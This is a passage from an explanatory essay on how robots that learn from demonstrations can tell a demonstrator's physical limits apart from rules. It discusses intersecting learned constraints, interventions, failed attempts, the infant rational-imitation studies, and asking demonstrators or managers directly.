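Qadri and colleagues propose something similar for constraints that depend on how well a demonstrator can brake or steer. The learner would infer a separate constraint from each of several demonstrators with different abilities, and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. Qadri and colleagues expect this intersection to approximate the true failure set, but leave testing it to future work.

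For the two cars approaching a wall, the weaker car's demonstrations rule out states with v² > 8d, and the stronger car's rule out states with v² > 16d. The intersection is v² > 16d, the same set that the stronger car's demonstrations rule out on their own. Adding more cars with weak brakes would not change it. In general, a state drops out of the intersection only if at least one demonstrator could have stayed safe from there. Combining demonstrators is therefore most useful when each can do something the others can't, as when one car brakes well and another steers well.

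The intersection also permits any state that at least one of the learned constraints permits. If five learned constraints each have an independent 5% chance of missing a truly forbidden state, the intersection misses it 23% of the time.

A more serious problem arises when a rule doesn't affect every demonstrator. Suppose a fast car could do 50 m/s but never exceeds a limit of 30 m/s, while a slow car has a top speed of 25 m/s. A learner that models the slow car correctly infers no constraint above 25 m/s, because the car's top speed already explains why it never goes faster. If the learner records those higher speeds as allowed, intersecting the two cars' constraints removes the speed limit inferred from the fast car. The learner should leave the slow car out of the comparison at speeds it can't reach.

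Some rules apply only to some agents. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency, but an ordinary car may not. The intersection of their constraints permits passing red lights, so an ordinary car that adopted it would break the law. The learner should therefore combine only demonstrators who are subject to the same rules as itself, but the recordings don't show which demonstrators these are. If the strong robot belongs to the hospital and the weak one to an outside firm, a rule against outside robots using the gates would explain the weak robot's detours as well as weakness does.

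Licences are harder still, because permission tends to go with ability. In a warehouse where the trained workers have forklift licences and the others have neither training nor a licence, only the trained workers drive. A robot that can drive a forklift but has no licence can't tell from this whether it needs one. The intersection would let it drive, since some workers do. It would help to observe a skilled driver whose licence has just expired. If this driver stops driving until the licence is renewed, a lack of skill can't be the reason. Such cases are rare, though, and a manager may have moved the driver to other work for an unrelated reason.

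### When does the learner have to intervene?

If no recording contains the right combination of ability and permission, waiting for more of them won't help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a comparable result about bias. They consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, learns from the results, and may misperceive them. If an option succeeds with probability μ, the person perceives a success with probability

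ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

where u is the chance that they perceive a success as a success and v is the chance that they mistake a failure for one. Someone who notices only half of all successes treats an option that succeeds 80% of the time exactly as an accurate person would treat one that succeeds 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two people apart. In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, Biechy and colleagues found that their classifiers were right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

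Intervention worked for a different bias, in which the person dismisses failures of an option they already believe in. The observer made a chosen option fail every time. An accurate person soon stopped choosing it, but the biased person continued. After 16 rounds of forced failures, the observer could distinguish the two about 95% of the time. It is still unknown whether passive observation could eventually identify this bias.

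Forcing failures doesn't reveal that someone notices only half of all successes if they perceive every failure correctly, because forced failures look the same to them as to anyone else. An intervention can distinguish competing explanations only if they predict different responses to it.

This rules out some obvious experiments on the courier who goes round the gate. A bonus for speed wouldn't help, because the courier would still go round whether the gate was locked or a strict rule forbade using it. Reducing the consequences of failure, which can reveal a lack of skill, wouldn't reveal a locked gate either. Unlocking the gate or suspending the rule would help, because each changes only one of the possible causes.

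Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that observers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with the person's consent. Unlocking a gate for a day burdens the courier less, but someone other than the learner usually has to agree to it, and the gate may be locked for a good reason.

### Failed attempts and restored abilities

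Demonstrators sometimes try something unprompted and fail, which helps tell the two apart. If a courier pushes at a gate and it won't open, they can't get through, and the attempt suggests that they know of no rule against it. Suppose new couriers try a gate on 30% of first visits if it is allowed and on 1% if it is forbidden. One attempt then makes the odds against a ban 30 times higher. A visit without an attempt makes the odds of a ban only 1.4 times higher, because most couriers wouldn't try the gate even if it were allowed.

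Failed attempts are valuable but hard to find. Experts rarely attempt what they know they can't do, and researchers often discard failed runs. Recordings of beginners would contain more failed attempts, but beginners would also break more rules they don't know about. Failure can also be expensive, as when a forklift driver tries to drive through a narrow gap beside glassware and breaks it.

A failed attempt can also hide a rule. People lock gates to enforce bans, so the courier may be unable to get through because passage is forbidden. A robot strong enough to force the lock would be wrong to conclude that the courier's weakness was the only obstacle.

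Removing the limit is a more direct test. If the courier gets a narrower trolley and starts using the gate the same day, the old trolley was the obstacle and the courier knows of no ban. If the courier still goes round, a ban becomes more likely, but the courier may just be following habit. Suppose 30% of couriers who are free to use the gate would never change their route. Then seeing the courier keep going round multiplies the odds of a ban by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many trips the learner records.

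A key is a worse test than a trolley because giving someone a key usually gives them permission to enter as well as the ability. If the courier then goes through the gate, the learner knows that the courier is allowed through now, but not whether a rule or the lock kept them out before.

### Visible signs of a limit

Some limits are visible in the recordings. For example, a video would show the courier's trolley. A well-known experiment suggested that even infants take such limits into account, although later studies have challenged this.

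In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király studied infants who watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants were given the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen free hands touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. All of them also used their hands.

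Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants were, in effect, considering whether the adult could have acted differently. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, so the action is worth copying. But if her hands are occupied, she has no better option and the infant does, so the infant has less reason to copy her. A constraint learner would need to reason in much the same way about a courier with a trolley.

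Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, with 71% of infants copying when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. They suspected that the adult's being wrapped in a blanket distracted the infants from her head movement. To test this, they added a condition in which the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, playing ball without using her hands. These infants had more evidence that her hands were occupied, yet 73% copied the head touch. This is strong evidence against the original explanation, although it comes from only 15 infants, and the adult could have let go of the blanket at any time.

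Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, so they may find the action easier to copy from an adult who does the same. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that Paulus and colleagues' results had other possible explanations. Beisert and colleagues point out that matching posture can't explain why infants copied the adult they had got used to seeing in a blanket.

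Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no effect. Among 63 children, 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. The margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with the original gap of 48 points. However, the adult in their studies didn't shiver or say that she was cold. They acknowledge that the children may have needed such cues, and they cite a later replication that included them, in which 65% copied the head touch when the hands were visible and 24% when they were covered.

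Evidence from other animals is mixed too. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a review, reports that chimpanzees copied a person's odd way of switching on a light only when the person's hands had been free during the demonstration. It also describes a wild chimpanzee that lost almost all use of its hands to a snare and developed an unusual way of scratching. Able-bodied chimpanzees that spent time with it copied the technique, though they did not need it.

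A visible limit is easy to observe and gives a constraint learner evidence about ability, but it doesn't show that the limit caused the behaviour. A courier who avoids the stairs while pushing a trolley may also be forbidden to use them. A learner trained on video might also treat couriers with trolleys differently only because trolleys are conspicuous. The blanket experiments suggest that its designers should therefore also test it with conspicuous objects that limit nothing, such as a brightly coloured hat.

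### Asking

A learner can ask the demonstrator about ability and permission separately. "Could you open that gate if nobody minded?" is about ability, and "Would anyone mind if you did?" is about permission. The wording matters because people say "I can't go through there" about both locked and forbidden gates.

Sincere answers can still be wrong. The forklift driver who expects to crash one time in five would give the learner that estimate, and a courier may repeat a rule that the building abolished last year. The learner should therefore ask the courier about the trolley and the building manager about the rules. Even the manager's answer may be too cautious, since refusing doesn't inconvenience the manager, while the robot has to make the detours.

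A robot that wants to use the gate itself can ask the manager whether it may, without working out the courier's reasons. The answer also accounts for rules that apply only to couriers or only to robots. But asking helps only with options the robot thinks to ask about, and each question takes up someone's time.

Whether a question is worth that time depends on how often the answer will matter. In the earlier example, where a ban had a probability of one third and a violation cost 8, the best choice without asking was to use the gate, at an average cost of 2.7 per trip. Over 100 trips the total is about 267, so a reliable answer is worth having if asking costs less than that. For a single trip, the robot should ask only if asking costs less than 2.7.
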